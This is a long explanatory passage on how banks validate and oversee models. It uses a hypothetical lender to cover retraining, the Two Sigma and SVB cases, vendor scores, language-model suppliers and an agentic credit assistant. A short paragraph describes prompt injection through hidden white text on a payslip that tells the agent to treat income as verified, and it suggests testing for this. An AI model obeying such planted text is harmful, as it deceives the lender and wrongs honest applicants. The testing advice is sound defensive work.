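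Replacing the model is the hard part for a lender. Northmere could keep its old regression working, which means continuing to pay for its data feeds and occasionally checking its estimates. Alternatively, loan officers could decide applications by hand. If the bank receives 400 applications a day and an officer can assess 20, it needs 20 officers, and it will not find them on the morning the model fails. A bank that has planned a replacement in advance will also be more willing to stop a model.

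### When retraining makes a new model

Approval applies to a particular version of a model. Retraining replaces that version, and the US agencies do not specify when a retrained model counts as a new one.

Full validation of every version is not practical. If Northmere retrained a tier 1 fraud model monthly and spent 12 staff-weeks validating each version, that one model would take 144 staff-weeks a year. This would occupy 3.6 validators, if each has 40 weeks a year for this work. Approving the first version and ignoring the rest is just as bad, because after two years the bank would be using a model that no independent reviewer had tested.

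To judge how much review a change needs, it is more useful to ask which of the validators' earlier conclusions might no longer hold than to count the changed lines of code. The line count is a poor guide because changing one number can matter more than rewriting a program.

| Change | What might no longer hold | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Newer records, with the same inputs and settings | Accuracy and stability | Tests agreed in advance |
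| A new data supplier, or deeper trees | Data quality, or how the model combines inputs | Validators test the affected parts before use |
| A new input, definition of default, method or use | Most of the original validation | Full validation as a new model |

The retraining in the first row can need the validators' attention even though the code, inputs and settings stay the same. Suppose a government lets borrowers skip payments for six months without penalty. The records then show few defaults, and a model that learns from them will underestimate risk. The validators' original conclusion that the data were suitable no longer holds.

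For a model that retrains often, the validators can approve a retraining procedure that fixes the inputs, the range of settings and the rules for choosing records. Each new version has to pass automatic tests before it goes live. It must be about as accurate as the current version on recent payments, stay within agreed error limits for each main group, and change no more than, say, 2% of decisions. If it fails, the old version stays in use and a person investigates. The bank keeps every version so that it can switch back within minutes.

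Validators can test such a procedure by replaying it month by month on two years of past data. They should also corrupt one month's data, for example by recording a tenth of the frauds as honest payments, to see whether the tests stop the faulty version.

Small changes can still add up. If each monthly version changes 1% of decisions from the one before, all 24 versions pass the 2% test, yet the last could produce a different decision from the first for nearly a quarter of customers. The bank should also compare each version with the last one that the validators examined in full, and call them back when the difference reaches perhaps 5%. Approval of the procedure should expire after a year in any case, since the tests can go out of date.

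All of this assumes that the bank knows when a model has changed.

### Two Sigma: changes to models in live use

Two Sigma is a New York investment adviser that uses computer models to choose securities for its clients. On 16 January 2025 the SEC (2025) announced that the firm had settled charges that it failed to reasonably address known weaknesses in those models. Employees recognized the weaknesses by March 2019, but the firm did not address them until August 2023. In the meantime, an employee made unauthorized changes to more than a dozen models. The firm repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts during the investigation and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties.

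The SEC sued the employee, Jian Wu, on 11 September 2025. According to FX News Group's *SEC charges quantitative model developer with defrauding Two Sigma* (2025), the complaint alleges that he secretly manipulated at least 14 models he had built or helped build between November 2021 and August 2023, and gained millions of dollars in pay by doing so. Prosecutors also indicted him for wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. According to Foley & Lardner's *Parallel SEC Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025), they allege that when the firm discovered the scheme, he made more unauthorized changes to hide the earlier ones. The firm dismissed him in 2024. The allegations against Wu are separate from the firm's own settlement.

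Even a perfect validation in October 2021 would not have protected clients from a change in November. The firm also had to control who could alter a model after approval. At Northmere, developers should not be able to change the live loan model without someone outside their team releasing each change. The validators can also store a digital fingerprint of the code and settings they approved, a short string calculated from the files. Altering a single number gives a different string, so comparing the stored fingerprint with that of the live files every day would reveal a change by the next morning.

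Someone at Two Sigma found the problem with access rights about 32 months before the first alleged manipulation. An independent reviewer could have recorded it as a high-severity finding with an owner and a deadline, and taken it to senior executives if the deadline was missed. Findings about access rights are easy to grade too low because the access causes no harm until someone abuses it.

### Silicon Valley Bank: changing the assumption instead of the risk

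Silicon Valley Bank, in California, had about $209 billion in assets when it failed on 10 March 2023. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds. Those bonds lost value when interest rates rose in 2022, as the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* recounts. The model in this case did not use machine learning, but the same problem can arise with any model that has adjustable assumptions.

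The bank measured its long-term exposure to interest rates partly by economic value of equity, the estimated value of its assets minus its liabilities. The estimate depends on how long the bank assumes customers will leave their deposits at low interest. Suppose a hypothetical bank has $100 billion of assets and $90 billion of deposits, leaving $10 billion of equity. If rates rise by one percentage point, assets with a duration of five years lose about 5% of their value, or $5 billion. Deposits with an assumed duration of two years fall in value by $1.8 billion, which benefits the bank because it owes less in today's money. Equity therefore falls by $3.2 billion, or 32%. If the bank instead assumes a deposit duration of four years, the value of deposits falls by $3.6 billion and equity falls by only $1.4 billion, or 14%. If the limit is a 20% fall in equity, the new assumption brings the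 bank back within it, although the bank has sold no bonds.

Silicon Valley Bank did something similar in April 2022, after its measure had been over the limit most of the time since September 2020. The bank lengthened the assumed duration of its deposits, relying on a consultant's study and its own analysis. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, from its April 2023 review, calls the change poorly supported. Most of the deposits were too recent to have much history, and customers tend to move money sooner when rates rise. The review's *Executive Summary* describes the assumptions as counterintuitive. From March to July, the bank also removed its hedges against rising rates. The measure was soon over the limit again.

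In October 2022 the bank changed its liquidity model, which estimated whether it could survive a sudden withdrawal of deposits. At the end of August the model had projected a shortfall of about $18 billion over 30 days. Two new assumptions cut the estimated need for cash by about $8 billion and $5 billion. The Federal Reserve's reviewers could not establish what management intended, but they concluded that a bank should not get back within its limits by changing the model's assumptions.

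Several groups could have objected. According to the Federal Reserve, the bank's financial risk group did more to work with the business than to challenge it. Since December 2020, internal auditors had noted incorrect data inputs and weak control of the interest-rate models, but they lacked the standing to get these problems fixed. The bank did not compare the models' past predictions with results. The risk committee saw the limit breaches, but the reviewers found no evidence that the full board did.

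Federal Reserve examiners also saw them, in three successive annual examinations. Their formal findings have two grades, "matter requiring attention" and the more serious "matter requiring immediate attention". Before November 2022 they raised their concerns about interest-rate risk only as advice or observations, or left them out. On 15 November they issued a finding of the lower grade because the bank's model had predicted rising interest income while actual income was falling. The reviewers later concluded that the weaknesses had deserved the higher grade. According to the Federal Reserve, the bank had 31 findings open at the end of the year, including this one. A long list can make it hard to see which item might cause the bank to fail.

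The public also stopped seeing the measure. Bloomberg Law's *SVB's 10-K omitted voluntary risk metric it had used for a decade* reported that the bank left economic value of equity out of its annual report of 24 February 2023, after including it for a decade. Two weeks later, customers withdrew more than $40 billion in one day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next.

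An independent reviewer could have treated the April change as a new version of the model and kept the old assumption in force until someone produced evidence for the new one. She could have asked how long deposits had stayed the last time rates rose, and reported the bank's exposure under both assumptions. That would not have stopped the run, since about 94% of the deposits were uninsured and their owners had good reason to withdraw them. But the directors would have had 11 months' warning from an unadjusted figure, while the bank could still have kept its hedges.

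## Models bought from vendors

So far Northmere's validators have been able to open the developers' code, search the raw records and ask the developers what they did. They often can't do any of this with a model bought from a vendor.

Suppose Northmere buys a fraud score for each of the 100,000 loan applications it receives a year. For each application, the bank sends the vendor 20 fields, such as name, address and phone number. The vendor combines them with its own records of applications to other lenders and returns a score from 0 to 999, where a higher score means a stolen identity is more likely. The vendor's developers know how the model works, but not how Northmere uses the score. The bank's head of fraud prevention owns the model and answers for its use, though he couldn't explain how the model produced any particular score. The validator may have only a user manual and a sales presentation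 to work from.

In ProSight's 2026 survey, 88% of institutions said they outsource some part of the model life cycle. ProSight's *Banks Push for Clarity on Outsourced Models* gives 70% for 2025, but that figure covers only development, implementation and validation, so part of the increase may come from the 2026 question being broader.

### What the bank cannot hand over

In their 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve and the other US agencies accept that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methodology, but apply the same principles to purchased models as to other models. They describe it as sound practice for a bank to understand the model's design, conceptual soundness, development data and performance, and to keep checking its output against real results. A bank that customizes the model should document and justify the changes, and evaluate them as part of validation.

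The agencies do not explain how a bank can understand development data it has never seen. A reviewer has to judge whether a two-page summary or a sample of records is enough for a tier 1 model. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC also told banks to keep as much knowledge in-house as possible and to plan for losing the vendor's model. The 2026 section on vendors omits both points.

An outside firm may do the validation, but the bank has to oversee the work and remains responsible for the model. In ProSight's *Mind the Model Gaps*, Trevor Woolley, model risk manager at Berkshire Bank, says of the risks, "They are our responsibility." Some decisions, such as which customers to score, where to set the cut-off and when to stop using the model, also depend on facts that only the bank has.

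In September 2026 the agencies proposed new guidance on outside suppliers of every kind, and comments closed on 16 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), banks would remain liable for what suppliers do on their behalf. The agencies recognize that a young technology company may be unable to share some information, and would let the bank decide whether other factors make up for the missing information. If the agencies adopt that wording, vendors will be able to cite it when they don't want to send documents.

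### Testing a model without seeing inside it

| What the reviewer does | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Changes inputs and watches the score | Sudden jumps, ignored fields, odd treatment of blanks | Faults in the training data |
| Compares scores with the bank's own results | Whether the model works for this bank's customers | Why it fails |
| Builds a simple benchmark | Whether the model is worth its price | Errors that both models share |
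| Reviews local settings | Wrong units, unsuitable cut-offs | Anything on the vendor's side |
| Obtains documents and test rights by contract | Training period, excluded groups, known weaknesses | Whether the documents are accurate, unless she can test them |
| Restricts use | Nothing, though it limits the damage | Whether the model is sound |

A validator can test a vendor's fraud score by changing one field in an application and requesting a new score. If the application has 20 fields, trying ten values of each takes 200 scores. Trying every combination of values for every pair of fields takes 19,000, which at 10 cents a score costs $1,900 for one applicant, so the validator has to choose which pairs to test. Invented applicants are of limited use because the vendor has no record of them at other lenders, so they show only how the model scores people without such records. Some contracts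 also forbid this kind of testing as reverse engineering.

Northmere's own results are better evidence. Suppose the vendor advertises that lenders catch 80% of frauds by investigating the 2% of applications with the highest scores. Northmere receives 500 fraudulent applications a year, and 300 of them, or 60%, are in the top 2%. Chance would rarely move that figure by more than about four points, so the model works less well at Northmere than advertised. Perhaps the vendor trained it mostly on credit card applications. The true figure could be even lower, because Northmere may have written off some frauds as ordinary bad loans.

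The validator has to check when the vendor calculated the scores. If she sends last year's applications for scoring today, the vendor's records may include later reports that those identities were stolen, including reports from Northmere itself. The model would then appear to have predicted thefts that someone had already reported to the vendor. She needs the scores the bank saved at the time, or new ones based only on what the vendor knew on the day of each application.

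She fits a regression with five inputs to Northmere's records as a benchmark, and the top 2% of its scores contains 280 of the 500 frauds. The vendor's model finds 20 more. At $10,000 a loan, the extra 20 are worth $200,000 a year, but the license costs $300,000. The benchmark would also cost something to run, but the owner now has to explain what the bank gets for the license fee.

Local settings are easy to neglect, although they are the only part of the system the validator can see in full. The vendor may have set the standard cut-off for lenders with twice Northmere's fraud rate. The bank may be sending monthly income where the vendor expects annual income, a mismatch like AXA Rosenberg's between decimals and percentages. The validator should also check what happens when the vendor's system fails to respond. If Northmere's software records a missing score as zero, every applicant will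 look safe until somebody notices the error.

If these tests leave serious doubts, the bank can restrict the model's use. If the vendor won't say what raised a score, Northmere can't honestly give refused applicants the legally required reasons, but it could still use the score to decide which applications an investigator should read.

### What vendors disclose

Few banks think vendors explain their models well. In ProSight's 2026 survey, 2% of respondents said vendors describe the hidden components of their models very or extremely well, compared with 1% and 3% in the previous two years. In the 2025 survey, 38% rated vendors' technical descriptions as moderately good or better, so a fair number of vendors may be adequate without being good.

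Banks less often receive evidence that someone independent has tested the model. Of the 2026 respondents, 48% said that a tenth or fewer of their vendors conduct independent validation and supply evidence of it, and 85% received validation reports from half of their vendors or fewer. When documents are deficient, 84% ask for more, but 10% accept the vendor's word that the analytics are valid.

Vendors have a commercial reason to keep their models secret. ProSight's *Proposed Contract Language Fills Gaps in Model Disclosure Standards* points out that software companies don't face the same supervision as their banking clients, and feel safer from competitors when clients know less about how a product works. A bank can try to get more disclosure through the contract. Northmere might ask for development documents, a test system, scores calculated as of past dates, and notice before any change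 to the model.

In 2025 ProSight found that banks with stronger contract language were nearly three times as likely to get useful disclosures. The language may explain only part of the difference, because a bank large enough to negotiate such clauses might have got the disclosures anyway. One respondent said that a vendor with most of the market may refuse.

Common formats would help smaller banks, which can't each negotiate their own. *Do banks need a nutrition label for their AI model data?* (Crosman, 2026) reports growing interest in a standard way of describing data and its sources, devised by the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body. Reviewers could then compare vendors more easily, though they would still need a way to check that the descriptions are accurate.

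### When refusal is not practical

Effective challenge depends on having the standing to get a model changed, and a bank's validator has no standing at a vendor. Northmere's validator may convince the bank's executives that the fraud score is faulty, but the vendor may still decide that one client's complaint doesn't justify a new version. The bank can threaten to leave, but banks almost never leave over a faulty model. In ProSight's 2026 survey, 96% of institutions had ended no vendor relationship over model risk deficiencies in the past three years. Although 14% said they stop using a vendor that falls short, most of them had evidently not done so in that period.

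Banks would presumably rate their vendors' explanations higher if this threat worked, even if no one carried it out. Will Kutteh, who directs the consortium that runs the survey, calls institutions "beholden to their providers" because building their own models can cost too much. Independent Banker describes how a small bank can become "captive" to the company that supplies its core system, the software that keeps customers' accounts. In September 2026, regulators proposed closer oversight of core providers and said that these firms sometimes give banks little transparency (Campbell, 2026, *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*).

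Banks more often record a validation finding (54%), reconsider the model's risk rating (49%) or monitor it more closely (44%). A finding that the vendor must repair something tends to stay open, because its owner at the bank can't do the repair. The validator will achieve more with a finding the owner can act on, such as one that calls for lowering the cut-off, capping the size of loans approved without a manual check, or getting quotes from two other vendors.

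The reviewer has the most influence before the bank signs. In 2025 a risk manager told ProSight that his team had found a serious flaw in an outsourced model for originating loans, and the bank declined to use it. Such a refusal doesn't end an existing relationship, so the 96% figure understates how often reviewers' objections succeed. But in the 2026 survey, model risk teams were closely involved in bringing in vendors at only 76% of institutions. After signing, the next good opportunity is renewal. If Northmere's contract runs for three years and requires six months' notice, the validation should be finished by month 30 and include the price of an alternative.

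### Whether many clients make a model safer

A vendor could fairly reply that its model has had more testing than anything Northmere could build. With 100 clients like Northmere, the vendor can learn from 50,000 frauds a year instead of 500, including rare schemes that a single bank might see only once. It can also measure the model's average performance to within about a third of a percentage point. A community bank with ten frauds a year can learn very little from its own results. Even if the model's true catch rate is 80%, that bank would see it catch six or fewer of the ten in about one year in eight.

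The average can still be 80% while Northmere gets 60%. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies likewise warn that a similar model may carry different risks at two banks. Each of the hundred clients may also assume that a bigger bank has examined the model properly. If none has, a fault in a new version reaches all of them at once. The vendor's evidence should count for a good deal in judging whether the code works and whether the model recognizes rare frauds, provided that the validator can see it, but for much less in judging whether the model suits Northmere's customers.

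### Suppliers of general-purpose AI models

Northmere also pays for access to a large language model, which it uses to read incomes from the payslips of 20,000 applicants a year. The US model guidance excludes generative AI, so the bank has to choose its own controls.

When companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic release a major model, they usually publish a system card, a report on tests of the model's abilities and safety. A card typically gives scores on standard problems and describes known failings, such as inventing facts, and dangerous abilities, such as hacking. Outside organizations also test some models. System cards often contain more than the seller of a fraud score discloses, and they give the validator a list of failings to look for and the name of the version the supplier tested. They usually contain little detail about training data.

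The supplier's reports also contain nothing about Northmere's payslips. Suppose the supplier reports 97% accuracy at reading documents. The validator tests the model on 500 of the bank's own payslips, many of them photographed at home, and it misreads 40, or 8%. At that rate the bank would record 1,600 wrong incomes a year instead of the 600 it expected. The supplier can't know how much each error matters to the bank either. An extra zero in an income could lead the bank to approve a loan it would otherwise refuse, while a misspelled employer's name may not matter.

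Government tests may add another kind of evidence. PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026) reports that the White House was creating a possibly voluntary checkpoint for the most powerful AI models before they reach the market, and that banks could come to treat it as a seal of inspection. Northmere might trust the supplier more after a pass, but someone would still have to check the payslips.

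Many banks get an AI supplier's model inside another vendor's software. McKenzie (2026), in *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors*, argues that banks are becoming accountable for systems they did not design and have no real insight into. The software vendor may have added its own instructions and data, which the AI supplier's system card can't cover, and the bank may not know which version of the model it is using.

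Versions matter because a bank's tests apply only to the one it tested. Some suppliers let customers stay on a fixed version for a while, but they eventually retire it. Northmere can keep an old version of its own loan model running while it investigates a new one, but here the supplier sets the date. (A model that the bank downloads and runs itself avoids this problem, if the bank has the staff to run it.)

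The validator can keep the 500 payslips and their correct answers, and test each new version on them. Suppose the old version reads 460 correctly and the new one reads 470, but the new one misreads 25 that the old one got right, 20 of them from one large employer. Northmere should deal with that employer's payslips before it switches. The validator should also run each version several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same request and she might mistake ordinary variation for a change. A daily run of a few dozen payslips would probably expose a large change that the supplier had not announced, but not a subtle one.

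### Shared and certified validation

Banks that buy the same vendor model could share some of the work of validating it. If 200 banks each spend six staff-weeks on validation, they spend 1,200 in total, much of it on the same questions. If one team answered the common questions in 40 staff-weeks, and each bank spent three on its own data and settings, the total would be 640. Shared validation could also recover some of the knowledge that a bank loses when it buys a model instead of building one, because a vendor that won't show its code to 200 banks might show it to one assessor bound to secrecy.

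In 2020 the FDIC asked for comments on a voluntary program to certify models and technology suppliers. It returned to the idea in 2026, working with bank and technology trade groups, according to Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026). *Banking Innovation Standards Development Organization*, a draft term sheet dated 21 July 2026, proposes that independent assessors test suppliers or their products, including models, against common standards. A registry would list each certificate with its scope, date and limitations.

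The certificate would supplement the bank's own work. Examiners would not penalize a bank for relying on it when taking on a supplier, but they could still act if the bank then managed the supplier badly. Mittal (2026), in *The FDIC's fintech certifications end where partnership risks begin*, argues that certification cannot account for the risks specific to one partnership. For example, an assessor could correctly certify Northmere's fraud score at 80% while it caught 60% of the bank's frauds. A bank short of staff may be tempted to file the certificate and skip the comparison with its own frauds.

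The drafters have yet to decide how to fund the program or what counts as a material change to a certified product. If vendors pay the assessors, the assessors would have the same conflict of interest as a consultant hired by the head of lending. Without a clear rule on changes, a certificate issued in January might describe a model that the vendor replaced in March. Clark Hill also asks whether certification will become a requirement in practice, and whether the new body will have the expertise to certify the latest technology.

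Industry groups have started their own programs. The Coalition for Financial Ecosystem Standards (CFES) has trained outside firms to certify fintech companies against its standards. A voluntary Third-Party Assessments and Standards Council followed in November 2026 (Jaeger, 2026, *New standard-setting body created to streamline how financial institutions assess third-party technology*). The American Fintech Council, one of the groups working with the FDIC, is a founding member, according to its news release on Targeted News Service.

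State insurance regulators are considering a draft framework from their national association, NAIC (2025), that would require vendors to register with state insurance departments before insurers could use their models for purposes such as pricing, claims and fraud detection. Insurers would stay accountable. In *NAIC's Third-Party Data and Model Vendors Regulatory Framework Strikes Some Sour Notes*, the law firm Carlton Fields expects objections to the draft's annual attestations, access for regulators and notices of material changes. The life insurers' trade group, ACLI, prefers a voluntary scheme that would recognize a vendor's AI policies and management without assessing individual models. That would be cheaper to run, but because a well-managed company can still sell a bad model, it would be little help to a reviewer judging a doubtful score.

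## Generative and agentic systems: who reviews them and how

Northmere's loan model decides most applications automatically, but loan officers still decide 20,000 a year by hand because the applicants have unusual incomes or missing records. Suppose the bank builds an agent to help the officers. The agent is a large language model connected to software tools, so it can open files, email applicants, request credit records and run the loan model. For each application, it collects payslips and bank statements, asks the applicant for anything missing, and drafts a one-page memo that recommends approval or refusal and gives reasons. A loan officer reads the memo and either signs it or changes it.

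Few banks had agents at the start of 2026. In ProSight's 2026 survey, 75% of institutions used generative AI but only 11% used agents.

### Assumptions that an agent breaks

The loan model only estimates the chance of default, so its reviewer knows what it is for. The agent, however, will attempt almost anything an officer types. Someone may ask it to compare two applicants or answer a complaint, and it will produce a plausible response even though nobody has tested it on that task. The bank therefore has to decide what the agent may do and block the rest in software. Northmere might let it read the applicant's own documents and send emails from approved templates, but not change records or send out decisions.

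The loan model also produces a number that the bank can later compare with what happened, which the Federal Reserve and the other US agencies call outcomes analysis. This works badly for a memo, because an applicant may repay even if the agent misread his income, or may lose his job and default even if the memo was perfect.

Reviewers can do better by splitting the memo into statements that have right answers, such as the applicant's income, employer and existing debts, and checking each against the documents. If a memo contains 12 such statements and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, about 11% of memos, or some 2,300 a year, will contain at least one mistake. The recommendation is harder to grade. The reviewers could ask two experienced officers to decide the same cases without seeing the memo. If the officers agree only 85% of the time, the bank can't expect the agent to agree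 with them much more often.

The agent can also follow a bad process and still write a good memo. For example, it might open another customer's file before recommending the right decision. Reviewers need a log of every step to detect this. A third of banks keep no logs for their generative AI models, according to a headline from Risk.net's 2026 benchmarking study.

It can also be unclear exactly what the reviewers approved, because the agent's behavior depends on the language model, the written instructions, the tools, the permissions and the documents it can reach. Adding "keep it short" to the instructions, for example, may cause the agent to drop a warning about irregular income. Because a language model's answers vary, reviewers should report how often the recommendation changes when they repeat a test case.

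Ownership is also less clear. The head of personal lending is responsible for credit decisions, the technology department runs the agent, the compliance department approves the wording of letters, and an outside company supplies the language model. If the agent gives an applicant a wrong reason for a refusal, each can blame another. The head of personal lending is the best owner, because she can stop her officers from using the agent.

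Unlike a scoring model, an agent may follow instructions hidden in text written by strangers. An applicant could put white text on a white payslip telling the agent to treat his income as verified. Reviewers can plant such text in test documents and count how often the agent follows the instructions.

### The American position, from April to November 2026

In a footnote, the agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the April guidance because these systems are "novel and rapidly evolving". The same footnote leaves banks to choose suitable governance and controls for whatever the guidance does not cover. At Northmere, the guidance covers the loan model but not the agent that runs it.

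Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, gave the reasons soon afterwards in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (Bowman, 2026). She said that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose, and that new technologies may need a different approach. She expected banks' other risk-management practices to cover generative and agentic AI. She also asked which parts of model risk management should apply to AI, but left the question open.

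"The footnote is not a reprieve," an opinion article in American Banker warned banks. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, also in American Banker, predicted that examiners would still ask a bank how it tests its agents and who challenges them. By June, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were raising AI in every routine examination, mostly to gather facts, according to a Reuters report summarized by Tolomia (2026).

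In April the OCC also said the agencies planned to publish a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. On 9 July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. The agencies do not appear to have published it since.

State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group followed with questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). Northmere has a national charter, so state examiners do not visit it, but they may ask a state-chartered competitor with the same agent for documents that Northmere's examiners don't request. A week later, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported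 that state attorneys general wanted Congress to reverse the federal agencies' direction. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, thought that examiners already had some tools to ensure these systems operate safely. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people familiar with the matter who said that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain the risks.

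### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) gave the agency's examiners a framework for looking at banks' AI. Following an executive order from that autumn, the OCC uses "super intelligence" to mean the technologies that US law calls artificial intelligence, along with their promise and potential, so the term covers even an ordinary chatbot.

The OCC's framework for examiners sets no expectations for banks, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks need not assess themselves against it. It is still the best available guide to the questions examiners may ask, so a sensible bank will prepare answers.

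The OCC's central suggestion is to classify a use of AI by its possible consequences, how much agency the bank has transferred to the system, and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less. In the agency's example, a simple program that follows fixed rules but can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts.

The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into tiers. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists the factors a bank might weigh, including whether a decision can be reversed, how sensitive the data are, how well anyone can explain the result, and what the system has permission to do. Northmere might sort three of its systems like this.

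| System | If it goes wrong | What it does unprompted | Human check | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing assistant for staff | A clumsy email | Nothing | Staff read every draft | Low |
| Credit agent | Bad loans and wrongful refusals | Collects documents, emails applicants | An officer signs each decision | High |
| Fixed-rule program that pays out loans | Money goes to the wrong account | Moves money | None before payment | High |

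None of the three is a model under the April guidance, which excludes the first two as generative AI and the third as rule-based software. A bank that reviewed only its models would miss all of them. The usual measure of a model's materiality wouldn't rank them accurately, because it doesn't account for what a system can do by itself. If Northmere later let the agent refuse small loans without anyone's signature, the risk would rise even though the portfolio and purpose stayed the same.

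The OCC is flexible about independence, saying that uses with higher consequences may warrant "more independent validation". According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its review to the consequences of a use, how fast the system changes, how much its answers vary and how much it relies on a supplier. Northmere could have a colleague of the developers check the writing assistant and reserve its validators for the credit agent.

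The OCC puts independent challenge and internal audit in one component of a group called assurance, whose stated aim is to provide evidence that controls keep working. That aim is more modest than effective challenge, which also requires people with the standing to get a model changed. A reviewer could confirm that an officer signs every memo, as the control requires, without asking whether the agent should be recommending refusals at all.

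The framework restores part of what the April guidance left out. The OCC tells examiners to supplement existing model risk practices, and according to Morrison Foerster's summary, some of those principles apply to development, validation and monitoring. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC did not issue the framework, so a bank and its parent company may face different questions about the same agent.

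### How other jurisdictions treat the same agent

CRA describes international approaches as increasingly divergent. They differ most clearly on whether the ordinary rules for models cover an agent. In Britain they probably do, because the PRA's definition of a model in SS1/23 includes methods with qualitative outputs, and a credit memo is a qualitative output. In Canada, OSFI's broad definition will cover the agent from May 2027. A bank using the credit agent in Toronto would then have to rate its risk and have it independently reviewed, while the US model guidance would not cover the same agent in New York.

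Singapore and Hong Kong have addressed AI separately. The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines in November 2025 that cover generative AI and agents. Banks would rate each use by its impact, its complexity and their reliance on it. Reliance is close to the OCC's idea of transferred agency. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority told banks in August 2024 to keep a person in control of decisions while customer-facing generative AI was at an early stage.

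The European Union has gone furthest by putting duties in law. Its AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and the duties for such systems now start on 2 December 2027. They include oversight by people who can understand the system's limits and stop it. But the company that builds a credit system generally checks its own compliance, so the Act alone does not provide an independent reviewer.

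### Model risk team or AI committee

Banks disagree about who should review generative AI and agents. Some assign the review to the model risk team. Others assign it to a separate committee that treats AI as a risk to the whole firm and has members from legal, security, compliance, technology and the business.

Supporters of the committee point out that many of the risks from Northmere's agent aren't modeling problems. A validator who can test a default estimate may know little about hidden instructions in payslips, customer privacy or supplier outages. Model risk teams are also busy, and Risk.net's study found them taking on more AI work with flat resources. If every writing assistant needs validation, staff will wait months for a tool that can do little harm, or use one without telling anybody.

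The argument for having the model risk team review agents is that it knows how to test systems and has a history of rejecting them. A committee can spend an hour discussing slides from the people who built an agent, then approve it without anyone having run it. Committees also divide responsibility among many people. American Banker's article on unanswered questions argues that a named person should be accountable for an agent, and notes that Enron had a risk committee. In Risk.net's study, most banks had set up AI governance committees, but ownership was fragmented.

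Institutions have moved quickly toward governing AI systems separately. In ProSight's 2026 survey, 59% of institutions recorded AI systems in a separate inventory, up from 14% a year earlier, and 28% gave responsibility for AI policy to a separate committee or working group, up from 4%. The agencies' exclusion can't have caused this, because the survey came first. The 45-point rise in separate inventories is too large to be due to chance, though some institutions may have had no AI systems to list in 2025.

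What happens to the systems on the separate list is more worrying.

| How the institution classifies the AI system | Validates at least sometimes | Never validates |
|---|---|---|
| As a model | 87% | 13% |
| In a separate AI inventory | 58% | 42% |
| As a tool that is not a model | 40% | 60% |

The 58% includes 38% that validate such systems only sometimes. Banks may class their most important systems as models, so the label isn't necessarily the reason for the difference. A list that includes many writing assistants should also get less validation than a list of credit models. But an agent like Northmere's might well go untested if it is on a bank's separate list, and 44% of respondents said they don't monitor or test individual uses of AI.

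The two sides are partly arguing about different jobs. One job is to decide whether Northmere should have a credit agent and what the agent may do, which calls for lawyers and security staff as well as modelers. The other is to find out whether the agent works. Northmere could let the committee decide, provided it first receives a test report from people who did not build the agent and do not work for the head of lending. The validators are the obvious people to write the report, with help from a security specialist. The committee's approval should lapse if the report is missing, since otherwise the committee will be tempted to approve the agent now and test it later.

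The OCC's framework fits this division fairly well. The agency tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, which weakens the case for having one committee handle all AI review. It also divides the work into sixteen components, most of which a model risk team could not review alone.

### Whether a person checking the output is enough

Banks mostly control AI by having someone read what it produces. In ProSight's survey, 71% of institutions used human review, while 22% tested whether outputs were reasonable, 10% measured how often a system invented facts and 6% tested for bias. The OCC also relied on human review when it wrote its framework with the help of AI, having a person review, edit and approve the text.

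Supervisors distinguish two forms of human oversight. A human in the loop approves each output before the bank uses it, such as a loan officer who signs a memo. A human on the loop watches the system at work and can step in, such as a manager who sees the day's refusals on a screen and can switch the agent off.

How well the officer's check works depends largely on how much time she has. Northmere's 20,000 cases come to about 80 each working day. An officer working alone can assess 20 a day, or one every 24 minutes, so the bank used to need four officers. If one officer is to do the work of four, she has six minutes for each memo, which is enough to read it but not to open the payslips behind it. If she opens them all, the bank saves little by using the agent.

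Suppose one memo in 20 contains an error that would change the decision. Of the 80 memos the officer reads each day, four would have such an error, and after a few weeks of mostly good memos she will probably read less carefully. If she catches 60% of the errors, 400 wrong decisions a year reach customers.

The bank can measure this by having reviewers slip 100 memos with known errors into the officers' normal work over several months, and withdraw them before any decision goes out. If the officers catch 60, their true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%. Human checks are the most common control on generative AI, but an article in the same Risk.net series as *Banks are automating GenAI testing, but scope varies widely* reports that few banks formally evaluate them and that many rely on judgment instead.

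Even a careful officer can't do the reviewer's job, because she sees one case at a time. Suppose the agent recommends refusing 30% of applicants whose payslips are in Spanish and 20% of similar applicants whose payslips are in English. Each refusal comes with sensible reasons, so the difference is visible only to someone who compares refusal rates across hundreds of cases. The officer also sees only the information the agent included, which won't show her that it failed to request, say, a second bank statement.

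The person who clears the memos isn't independent either. She works for the head of personal lending, and her targets may depend on how many memos she clears. Human review is best treated as a control that belongs to the business, and the independent reviewers have to test it like any other. It can justify a lighter independent review of a harmless system, but for the credit agent it adds to what the reviewers have to test.

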